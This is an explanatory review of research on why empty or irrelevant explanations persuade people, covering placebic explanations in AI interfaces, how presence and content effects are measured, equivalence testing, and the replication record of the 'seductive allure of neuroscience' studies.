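# Why empty or irrelevant explanations persuade: technical detail and placebic reasons in AI interfaces

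## What makes an explanation empty, and how its effect is measured

People often rate an explanation as better when it includes technical detail that explains nothing, and they sometimes accept a reason that gives them no information. Psychologists first studied both tendencies in explanations people give each other. Since about 2019, researchers have run similar experiments on AI systems. Most of this work belongs to explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods and displays meant to show why an AI system gave a particular output. The practical question is how much people's approval of an explanation depends on its content.

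### Four versions of one recommendation

Take an invented case. An app advises a farmer to wait ten days before sowing maize, and its designers are choosing between these messages:

- No explanation: "Wait ten days before sowing."
- A placebic explanation: "Wait ten days before sowing, because our algorithm has calculated that this is the best time for your field."
- Superfluous technical detail: the placebic message, followed by "The algorithm is an ensemble of 400 gradient-boosted decision trees."
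- An informative explanation: "Wait ten days before sowing, because your soil is at 7°C and maize germinates poorly below about 10°C."

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but gives the reader no new information. The farmer already knew that the app runs on an algorithm, and presumably took it for granted that the app recommends the date that comes out best. Whether an explanation is empty depends on the reader, because the same sentence would inform someone who thought an agronomist picked the dates by hand.

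The remark about decision trees may be true, and an engineer might want it for some other purpose, but it does not help explain why the answer is ten days and not zero. It would be just as irrelevant in the cold-soil message, but adding it there would not make that message empty. An explanation can therefore include superfluous technical detail without being empty.

The cold-soil message is informative because its content is relevant to deciding what to do. Researchers use various names for this kind of explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, call it "actionable" and require it to add new information that depends on the underlying model. Their placebic texts mostly restated facts that participants had already seen. They note that tautologies or off-topic remarks would also count as placebic, and might affect people differently from restatements.

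Empty explanations differ from false ones, though the two are easy to confuse. "Wait, because your field is flooded" is false if the field is dry, but it makes a claim the farmer can check by looking. The placebic message is true and gives the farmer nothing to check. Shymanski and colleagues also distinguish placebic explanations from random, misleading and false ones, which they consider generally unsuitable as a baseline.

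An explanation can also be unfaithful to the model. Suppose the app ignores soil temperature and copies the neighbours' sowing dates. The cold-soil message would then be true of maize but wrong about how the app works. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately conveys a true understanding without hiding important details, and concedes that the notion is hard to define. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, use "bogus" for explanations that are plausible but low in faithfulness. A careful reader can notice that a placebic explanation is empty, but nobody can tell from the wording alone that a plausible one misreports the model.

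### Where explanations come from and why designers add them

Many explanations of AI output start from a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. In SHAP, a common method, the scores and a base value add up exactly to the prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) write this in *Quality Without Usefulness* as f(x) = φ₀ + Σφᵢ, where f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ the base value and φᵢ the score of input i. If the farming model's base value is a wait of 2 days, soil temperature might add 6, the weather forecast might add 3 and soil type might subtract 1, for a prediction of 10 days. SHAP calculates the score for soil temperature by comparing predictions with and without that input for every combination of the other inputs, then taking a weighted average of the differences.

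Such a score describes only the model. A score of +6 means that soil temperature raised the model's answer by six days, but it doesn't show whether cold soil actually harms maize. Lukassen and colleagues also note that reading these scores takes statistical training that most of the intended audience lacks, so designers often turn the scores into prose.

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, list reasons for making AI systems intelligible, several of which concern finding faults. For example, one model of pneumonia deaths had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, probably because asthma patients received quick and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that treatment. Doctors could spot the problem because the model's terms were readable.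 Weld and Bansal also mention giving users better control over a system and meeting legal demands for explanation.

User acceptance is also on their list. People are happier with an algorithmic decision, and more likely to accept it, when it comes with an explanation. An explanation needs content to expose the asthma problem, but it is much less clear that it needs content to win acceptance.

Weller raised this worry in 2017 and separated an explanation's audience from its beneficiary. When a developer debugs a model or a borrower challenges a refusal, the explanation broadly benefits society as long as it is faithful. But a company may also explain decisions so that users feel comfortable enough to keep using its product, in which case the users are the audience and the company is the beneficiary. Weller cited a 1978 experiment in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a copying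 machine about as often for an empty reason as for a real one, when the favour was small. He warned that the owner of an AI system might likewise hand out empty explanations as "a psychological tool to soothe users". This was a conjecture based on an experiment that did not involve AI, and testing it requires a way to measure whether users were soothed.

### What researchers measure

Studies in this area measure at least five different things, and one is often used in place of another. The table shows a hypothetical farmer's results after ten decisions about whether to sow or wait. The app was right about six of them.

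| Outcome | How a study might record it | The farmer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction | Agreement with "I was satisfied with the explanations" | 6 out of 7 |
| Felt understanding | Agreement with "I understand why the app chose this date" | 6 out of 7 |
| Self-reported trust | Agreement with "I trust the app's recommendations" | 3 out of 7 |
| Reliance | Recommendations followed | 9 of 10 |
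| Task accuracy | Correct decisions | 7 of 10 |

The farmer's responses are consistent with one another. The messages read well, the farmer has had poor experiences with farm software, and a busy week leaves no time to measure the soil. The farmer followed nine recommendations, including all six correct ones and three of the four wrong ones. Following those three wrong ones is over-reliance, which neither the trust rating nor the total of nine shows.

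Real people show similar gaps between what they say about AI and how they use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students described AI as unreliable, especially at mathematics, but relied on it anyway because it was available at two in the morning. The fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between people's trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow it, so trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. That relationship is far too weak for a trust rating to replace a record of what people did.

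Explanations can also change one measure without changing another. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, one explanation format, called hybrid, raised participants' stated trust in the first of two experiments. No format improved any measure of whether that trust was appropriate.

Questionnaire wording can further blur the line between self-reports and behaviour. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes the item "I would rely on the AI system's recommendations". People who agree with it are predicting their own behaviour, so their answers are self-reports.

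If the farmer had already decided to wait, following the app's advice to wait proves little about the app's influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had people decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The share of people who switch to the AI's answer shows only influence. To judge whether their reliance was appropriate, a researcher must also know whether the advice was right.

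People can be poor at telling whether an AI system is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model. When they were not told the correct answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. High reliance on an AI system is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are good.

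### Separating presence from content

To test whether the cold-soil message works, researchers could give it to one group of farmers and give another group only the recommendation. Comparison with a no-explanation condition is a common method, according to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of XAI experiments. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert argue that this comparison could be unfair because even a placebic explanation may raise trust.

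The remedy is a third group, or arm, that sees the placebic message. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, who tried this with a nutrition app, argued that only a placebic baseline lets researchers credit an effect to an explanation's content. Here are invented averages for the farming app:

| | None | Placebic | Informative |
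|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported trust (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Correct decisions | 52% | 51% | 66% |

The presence effect is the placebic average minus the no-explanation average. The content effect is the informative average minus the placebic one. Together they make up the whole difference between the informative arm and no explanation:

total effect = presence effect + content effect

The explanation raises trust by 1.3, of which 1.1 comes from showing any reason at all and 0.2 from the content. It also raises correct decisions by 14 points, and this gain comes entirely from the content. Showing any reason at all lowers correct decisions by 1 point, and the content raises them by 15.

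A study with only the "none" and "informative" arms would show the trust gain of 1.3 but could not separate the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its content. If the placebic average had been 3.9, the presence effect would have been 0.1 and the content effect 1.2, but the two-arm study would still have shown a gain of 1.3.

The sum always holds by arithmetic, but the label "content effect" can be inaccurate. If the informative message is also longer or comes with a chart, the difference between it and the placebic message includes the effect of the length or the chart. Replacing the placebic arm with random explanations, which *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) gives as an example of a second baseline, also changes the comparison, because a random explanation may be visibly wrong as well as unhelpful.

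People who saw no explanation cannot rate their satisfaction with one, so a study can estimate a content effect on explanation satisfaction but not a presence effect. Measuring the effect of superfluous technical detail requires a separate comparison, between an explanation with the detail and the same explanation without it.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

If people like empty explanations as much as informative ones, the content effect is about zero. Researchers often support this claim by reporting that the two arms did not differ significantly. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if data at least this far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time when the true difference is zero. A non-significant result is not enough to support the claim, because it can mean either that the difference is tiny or that the study was too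 small to detect it. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, an ordinary p-value can argue against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

The mistake is common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. The mistake also occurs in this literature. The chess study *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between placebic and actionable explanations, but concluded that users were equally satisfied.

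An equivalence test directly tests whether a placebic message and an informative one produce nearly the same trust. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, say half a point on the seven-point trust scale. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypotheses are that the informative message beats the placebic one by at least 0.5 and that it trails by at least 0.5. If the data reject both, any remaining difference is probably smaller than the margin. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5.

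In the invented trust scores, the informative arm leads by 0.2; suppose the standard deviation in each arm is 1.2. With 30 farmers per arm, the 90% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7. It includes zero and extends past 0.5, so the study has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 200 per arm and the same averages, the interval runs from about 0.0 to 0.4. The difference is still not significant, but the researcher can now call the arms equivalent within half a point. With 1,000 per arm, the lead of 0.2 would be statistically significant but still too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out these combinations, along with the case of a clear difference that fails the equivalence test.

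Establishing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a large sample. Lakens calculates that, when the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes about 70 people per arm for a margin of half a standard deviation and 429 for a fifth of a standard deviation. Even a wide margin of 0.8 standard deviations takes 28, and the nutrition-app study had ten.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues ran equivalence tests comparing placebic with actionable explanations, with 63 people per arm and a margin of 0.5 on seven-point scales. Satisfaction with the AI agent narrowly met the criterion for equivalence (p = .048). Ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not (p = .416), though the ordinary test found no significant difference there either (p = .091).

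Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for setting the equivalence margin, and ask researchers to state and justify their choice. A margin of half a point seems small compared with a presence effect of 1.1. But if the presence effect were only 0.3, a large enough study could find the placebic message equivalent both to the informative one and to no explanation.

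## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations of behaviour

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added remarks about the brain that explained nothing to explanations of well-known psychological findings. People without training in neuroscience rated the poor explanations as considerably better with these remarks than without them.

At about the same time, two other psychologists reported that pictures of brains make research seem more credible. Writers often cite the two results together, but they are separate claims, and later studies have supported only the first.

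### One finding, four explanations

The study covered 18 psychological findings. In one, the "curse of knowledge", people read a list of facts that about half the population knew. They said which facts they knew and estimated what percentage of other people would know each one. Those who knew a fact overestimated how many others did. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might estimate that 80% of people would know it, when only 50% did.

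Participants read a description like this one, followed by an explanation. Each explanation existed in four versions, given here in shortened form:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. |
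| Circular | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves. | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves. |

The good explanation offers a mechanism, while the circular one restates the finding, which makes it placebic for anyone who has just read the description.

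The remark about the frontal lobes adds nothing to the explanation in either row. It names a part of the brain involved in judging one's own knowledge, but it doesn't explain why guesses about what other people know are too high rather than too low. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, a later paper on the same effect, explains more generally that the added jargon mostly restated the description in neuroscience terms.

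Weisberg and colleagues checked their own judgement that the brain remarks were irrelevant by including neuroscience experts as one of their three groups of participants. If the remarks had contributed anything to the explanations, the experts should have preferred the versions that included them, but they did not.

### Novices, students and experts

Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. The researchers tested 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts. Each novice and expert judged both good and circular explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without, so they could not compare explanations that included neuroscience with ones that did not. The student group was too small to split, so every student saw all four kinds.

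The novices' average ratings were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |

The main result is that adding neuroscience raised novices' ratings of the bad explanations (second row). Novices who saw no neuroscience rated these circular explanations well below the midpoint of the scale, while those who saw them with a remark about the brain rated them just above it. Ratings of the good explanations barely rose.

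The novices still preferred good explanations to bad ones when both mentioned the brain. But the irrelevant detail cut the effect of an explanation's content on their ratings by more than half, from 1.59 points to 0.74.

Despite their course, the students also rated circular explanations higher when these mentioned the brain. Adding neuroscience did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones. Experts can see that the frontal-lobe remark is irrelevant, and they apparently count it as a fault in an otherwise good explanation.

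### What else the brain remarks changed

The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, called the paper excellent but thought it supported only modest conclusions. The explanations with neuroscience were longer, and there was already evidence that length alone can change how people see an explanation. They were also more complex, since each contained two apparent explanations, one psychological and one neural. Neuroskeptic argued that, strictly, the data showed that people prefer longer explanations with more jargon. A third condition, with extra psychology in place of the neuroscience, would have helped separate these possibilities.

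Weisberg and colleagues had largely granted this in the original paper, writing that their results might not be limited to neuroscience, or even to psychology. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) replied more fully in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. They found that longer explanations did get higher ratings, but that neuroscience raised ratings independently of length.

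In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) noticed that adding neuroscience to the original circular explanations had also changed their grammar. Without neuroscience, the restatement came straight after "happens because", where it was easy to notice. With neuroscience, a remark about the frontal lobes followed "because", and the restatement moved into a separate sentence. The remark might therefore have hidden the circularity just by separating the two, as any irrelevant remark could have done. This would also explain why only the circular explanations benefited, since a good explanation has no circularity to hide.

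Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the neuroscience to the end and left the explanation itself intact. The neuroscience still raised ratings, but for good explanations as well as circular ones. Sentence structure therefore does not fully explain the effect, though it may well explain why the effect was earlier limited to bad explanations.

One of Neuroskeptic's two further complaints was that the three groups were hard to compare. The paper did not explain how the researchers had recruited the novices. The experts were about seven years older on average and might have differed from the others in education, intelligence or beliefs as well as in knowledge of neuroscience.

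The other complaint was about the size of the effect. The neuroscience added roughly one point on a seven-point scale, and Neuroskeptic thought it impossible to say whether that was a lot or a little. Without any neuroscience, novices rated good explanations 1.59 points higher than circular ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to the circular explanations raised their ratings by 0.89 points, or 56% as much. The effect was large by that standard, but the study did not measure what readers would go on to believe or do.

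### Repeating the text experiment

The 0.89 figure came from 81 people, and later estimates are smaller. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the comparison for bad explanations in five experiments with a total of 797 online workers. Neuroscience raised the average rating in every experiment, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. The average increase, weighted by sample size, was about 0.34 points. Pooling these experiments with the original study gave an estimate of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

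An effect of 0.40 is a little under half the original but clearly above zero. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so the effect is also roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The smallest of the five effects was not statistically significant, so a team that had run only that experiment, with 121 people, could easily have reported a failed replication.

The online workers were also less critical than the 2008 novices. They rated circular explanations without neuroscience slightly above the midpoint, while the novices had rated them about three-quarters of a point below it. If readers do not notice that an explanation is circular, there is less for added neuroscience to hide. That may account for part of the drop in the effect, along with the usual tendency of first reports to overestimate.

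Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe two studies by Rhodes and co-workers that used mock news articles about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. These studies also found that the neuroscience made the articles more persuasive.

The most informative recent test is *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. They used the original 18 findings in an online survey in German and English, and put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation stayed almost the same with and without it. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from 430, most of whom rated four explanations, one of each kind.

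Participants chose one of six levels to describe their expertise, from no high school diploma to a senior post in neuroscience or a related field. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise rose (p < .001). Väth and colleagues report the effects as model coefficients, which the table converts into odds ratios. A figure of 2 means adding neuroscience doubled the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale, and a figure below 1 means it lowered those odds.

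| Level of expertise | People | Effect of adding neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

In the same model, replacing a circular explanation with a good one multiplied the odds by 2.0. For participants whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain therefore raised the odds as much as providing a good explanation. The model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level of education to the next, so its estimates for the smallest groups depend heavily on the trend across the other groups.

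These results partly address Neuroskeptic's complaint about the three groups, because everyone took the same survey and expertise varied by degree. Something else that comes with a doctorate, such as long practice in reading arguments, could still be what protects people from the effect.

Väth and colleagues did not reproduce the finding that made the 2008 paper famous, that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. They found no significant interaction between the quality of an explanation and the presence of neuroscience. That alone does not prove that neuroscience helps both equally, but it agrees with what Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found once they had fixed the wording. Both studies kept the explanation separate from the remark about the brain. The more general finding, that people who don't know much neuroscience prefer explanations that include it, is better supported.

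Participants were also surprisingly lenient towards circular explanations, rating them 0.20 on average on the scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.89 for good ones. Even some experienced academics gave a mere restatement two or three points. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations, so a study that uses a single example can easily mislead.

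Väth and colleagues had their own such study, a classroom exercise that their senior author had run since 2008 with biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen. Each student rated one explanation from the curse-of-knowledge example on a scale from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, adding neuroscience to the good explanation lowered its average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, but adding it to the circular one made little difference (−0.04 without, 0.07 with). These undergraduates responded much as the experts had in 2008. They may have known enough biology to be unimpressed by the neuroscience, or the example may be unusual. Results also varied widely between year groups, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

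Among studies closely related to the text experiment, there is one recorded failure to replicate. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2016 study that extended the effect from psychology to other sciences. Boyce and colleagues (2023) repeated that study as part of a series of student replication projects and found no significant benefit from the irrelevant detail (p = .376). But they also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones (p = .062), although that preference had been particularly strong in the original. Because the replication did not clearly detect even that preference, it is weak evidence against the subtler effect of irrelevant detail.

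### Pictures of brains

The claim that brain pictures make scientific reasoning more convincing began with McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*. In their first experiment, 156 undergraduates read three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each with a conclusion that the data did not support. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves maths skills. Every student saw one article with a brain picture, one with a bar graph and one with text only, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. The articles with brain pictures scored highest.

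Brain pictures are more intricate than bar graphs, so the second experiment compared them with colourful maps of brain activity that few readers would recognise as a brain. The brain pictures again scored higher among 128 students, but the evidence was weak because the reported statistic, t(127) = 1.85, corresponds to a p-value of about .07 in an ordinary two-sided test.

The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Of the 108 students who read it, those whose copy included a brain picture agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. The picture did not affect whether they thought the headline was a good summary. Across the three experiments, the effects ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

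Even the comparison with bar graphs was imperfect, because the brain picture gave readers more information. The argument in the television article depended on two activities producing similar brain activity. The bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, but the brain picture also showed that the active patches had similar shapes and positions. This was weak but relevant evidence, so a reader could reasonably have given the article a slightly higher rating because of it.

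Within five years, McCabe and Castel's paper had more than 200 citations. Other writers were making stronger claims than McCabe and Castel had, using the paper to warn that brain scans could mislead juries and distort research funding, although hardly anyone had tried to repeat the experiments.

Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment after their own attempts to build on the finding had failed. They chose the BBC article because it had produced the largest effect, and tested 1,971 people in ten experiments, online and on paper. In four of the ten, readers who saw the brain image agreed slightly less with the article's conclusion than those who did not. When the researchers combined their results with the original data, the estimated effect of the image was 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

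The large sample gives an interval narrow enough to make any effect bigger than about half the original implausible. This is a stronger result than nonsignificance alone, though a tiny effect remains possible.

Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, reached a similar conclusion with different materials. In three experiments with 988 participants in total, they compared brain scans with ordinary photographs and, in two of the experiments, with bar charts. The scans never made readers rate the reasoning more highly or agree more with the conclusions. Scans made the research seem more interesting than photographs or charts did in the first and smallest experiment, but not in the two larger ones. In the largest, with 614 people, average agreement on a five-point scale was 3.72 with a brain scan, 3.74 with a photograph and 3.67 with a bar chart.

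A narrow exception may arise when people can compare brain pictures directly with other ways of displaying the data. *Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found no bias towards brain pictures in four experiments, but did find one in a fifth that allowed this comparison. Newspaper readers seldom see the same story illustrated in two ways. Direct comparison also doesn't guarantee the effect. Participants in the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues saw some explanations with neuroscience text alone and others with text and a brain picture, and the pictures had no additional effect.

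### Why the text effect survived

One early suggestion was that the public had grown more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. Michael and colleagues ran their five text experiments to test this. If readers had learned to distrust neuroscience in general, irrelevant remarks about the brain should also have stopped making explanations more convincing, but they still did.

A better explanation is that the experiments compared different things. Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that mentioned the brain with explanations that did not. McCabe and Castel added pictures to articles that were already about brain imaging. Michael and colleagues suggest that the text of such articles may already be about as persuasive as neuroscience can make it, so a picture can add little. The experiments above do not show whether a brain picture would make an explanation with no neuroscience more persuasive.

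In the text experiments, people rated how satisfying or how good an explanation was, whereas in most of the picture experiments they said whether they agreed with a conclusion. Someone can find an explanation more satisfying without becoming more convinced of the conclusion it is supposed to support.

A meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications, cited by Väth and colleagues, fits this reading. Across text, pictures and mock trials, irrelevant neuroscience had a small but highly significant effect on laypeople, about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and text had a larger effect than pictures. With outliers excluded, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations on ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding, but only 0.09 on agreement with the material. However, the split by type of question was decided only after the results were in. Eleven of the 18 experiments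 on agreement were the original BBC-article experiment and its ten replications, which tested pictures, so the low figure for agreement partly reflects the weaker effect of pictures.

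## Why technical wording makes explanations more satisfying

The remarks about the brain in the 2008 experiment made the explanations longer, added technical terms, referred to a respected science and mentioned a physical process underlying the behaviour. Any of these could have raised the ratings. Researchers have since varied them one at a time.

### One example and its rival predictions

Take the circular explanation of the curse of knowledge again: people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues wrote three irrelevant sentences that could follow it, paraphrased here:

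- Neuroscience: self-knowledge engages a circuit in the frontal lobes.
- Social science: self-knowledge develops jointly in people raised in interdependent societies.
- Genetics: self-knowledge goes along with epigenetic changes in the structure of DNA.

None of the three explains why people overestimate what others know. The proposed causes differ in which sentences they expect to help:

| Proposed cause | Prediction for this example |
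|---|---|
| Length | All three sentences help about equally. |
| Brain pictures | A brain scan helps more than the frontal-lobe sentence alone. |
| Prestige of the science | The frontal-lobe and DNA sentences help more than the one about societies. |
| The brain as the engine of the mind | The frontal-lobe sentence helps most, because it seems the most pertinent. |
| Jargon | "Frontal lobes" helps more than a plain mention of the brain. |
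| Reduction to a more basic level | The frontal-lobe sentence helps, and so does chemistry in an explanation from biology. |
| Intuitive dualism | The frontal-lobe sentence helps because the behaviour is mental. Chemistry has no such effect in biology. |
| Filling a gap | A technical remark helps this circular explanation but would not help a complete one. |

### Length, pictures and prestige

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested the first four predictions on 385 students in four experiments. Each student rated 18 explanations, some good and some circular, on a seven-point scale. "Hard science" here covers genetics, biology, biochemistry, physics, mathematics and computer science.

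| Experiment | Students | Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | Neuroscience vs nothing added | +0.88 |
| 1 | 91 | Neuroscience with a brain picture vs neuroscience alone | +0.05 (not significant) |
| 2 | 90 | Neuroscience vs nothing added | +0.48 |
| 2 | 90 | Social science vs nothing added | +0.18 (not significant) |
| 2 | 90 | Neuroscience vs social science | +0.31 |
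| 3 | 96 | Neuroscience vs hard science | +0.33 |
| 3 | 96 | Hard science vs social science | +0.20 |
| 4 | 108 | Neuroscience vs hard science | +0.36 |
| 4 | 108 | Hard science vs social science | −0.07 (not significant) |

In the first experiment, adding the irrelevant sentence raised ratings more than giving a good explanation instead of a circular one, which raised them by only 0.70. Adding the picture barely raised ratings.

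The second experiment suggests that length isn't the whole cause, because the neuroscience and social-science sentences were about equally long. However, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins noted that the social-science sentences may have seemed off-topic and lowered ratings, hiding a benefit of length. They therefore also shortened the explanations with neuroscience, so that explanations with and without it each had a long and a short version. Their method section lists 381 participants, but the abstract gives 322. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without averaged 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Length and neuroscience each independently raised ratings by about a fifth of a point.

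Length is therefore one of the causes. But the long versions without neuroscience were padded with irrelevant psychology, which at least sounds relevant to a psychological finding, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from detail that seems relevant.

The prestige account has less support. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked students to rate the rigor and prestige of various sciences, and how far an expert's knowledge exceeded a layperson's. Neuroscience scored highest, followed by the other natural sciences and then the social sciences. If prestige drove the ratings of explanations, those with hard-science sentences should have scored clearly higher than those with social-science ones. They scored 0.20 points higher in one experiment and slightly lower in the next.

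Poor sentence quality does not explain why students rated explanations with hard-science sentences below those with neuroscience sentences. When 39 other students judged the sentences without the explanations, hard science scored 5.03 out of 7, neuroscience 4.57 and social science 4.36. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, and so accept a remark about the brain as part of an explanation of behaviour.

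A simpler explanation is that readers want detail that seems relevant, whether or not it concerns the brain. Some of the hard-science sentences had little to do with the topic. The one used for babies' arithmetic gave a formula for the time needed to reach a target, based on its distance and size. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues accepted that relevance could be part of an argument's quality. They suggested comparing neuroscience with superfluous psychology, which is as relevant to behaviour but less prestigious.

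Careless thinking does not seem to be the cause either. The students took reasoning tests, including the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Students who did well on such tests were generally somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were no less impressed by neuroscience than other students, apart from one weak correlation in the second experiment.

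### Plain words about the brain

To test the effect of jargon, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins wrote two versions of each explanation with neuroscience. One used terms like "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe", while the other used "brain scans" and "visual area". The two versions were rated about equally. The 86 people who read the technical version gave an average rating of 0.29, the same as the average for both versions combined. Explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03.

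So a plain mention of the brain was enough, and technical terms added nothing detectable. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not run an equivalence test, and they took the ratings for explanations without neuroscience from their earlier experiment, which had not screened out inattentive participants. The result also covers only jargon added to an explanation that already mentions the brain, not jargon added to one that would otherwise contain no detail.

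### Reduction to a more basic science

Scientists often explain things by looking one level down, such as explaining an animal's behaviour through its hormones. People may have learned to expect this, which would explain the appeal of neuroscience, the level below psychology. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using six sciences ordered from highest level to lowest: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They wrote explanations of 24 phenomena, some using only the phenomenon's own science and some adding irrelevant detail from the level below. For physics, the added detail concerned smaller particles or more fundamental forces.

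One item asked why male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also bob them when another male is near. The good explanation was that they are defending territory and head-bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are seeking mates and head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions of both ended by linking aggressive behaviour to testosterone. The four versions differed in length by at most four words.

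The final sample was 147 online workers and 112 students. Explanations with reductive detail averaged 1.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.04 for those without. The model's estimate of the effect was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42). When Hopkins and colleagues analysed each science separately, the effect was clear only in psychology. The differences in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were in the same direction but not statistically significant. In social science, explanations with added psychology scored lower than those without (0.90 against 1.13).

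Neither reduction nor prestige easily explains the reversal, because psychology is more basic than social science and participants rated it as more prestigious. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people also dislike explanations at the level of the person, which would make psychological explanations less satisfying.

Another problem with the lizard item is that the testosterone sentence mentions aggression, which is the key to the good explanation and is otherwise missing from the bad one. Adding the sentence to the bad explanation therefore gives readers a hint of the real answer. Experts had confirmed that the reductive detail added nothing to the explanations, but here it may have helped readers a little.

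Later attempts have not supported a general preference for reduction. The failed student replication recorded by FORRT is only weak evidence. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from three preregistered online experiments, which could not reproduce the effect even with some identical materials. It suggests that the effect may be weaker than first thought, or may be changing over time. An earlier conference summary, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), also reports no differences between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservative and liberal participants.

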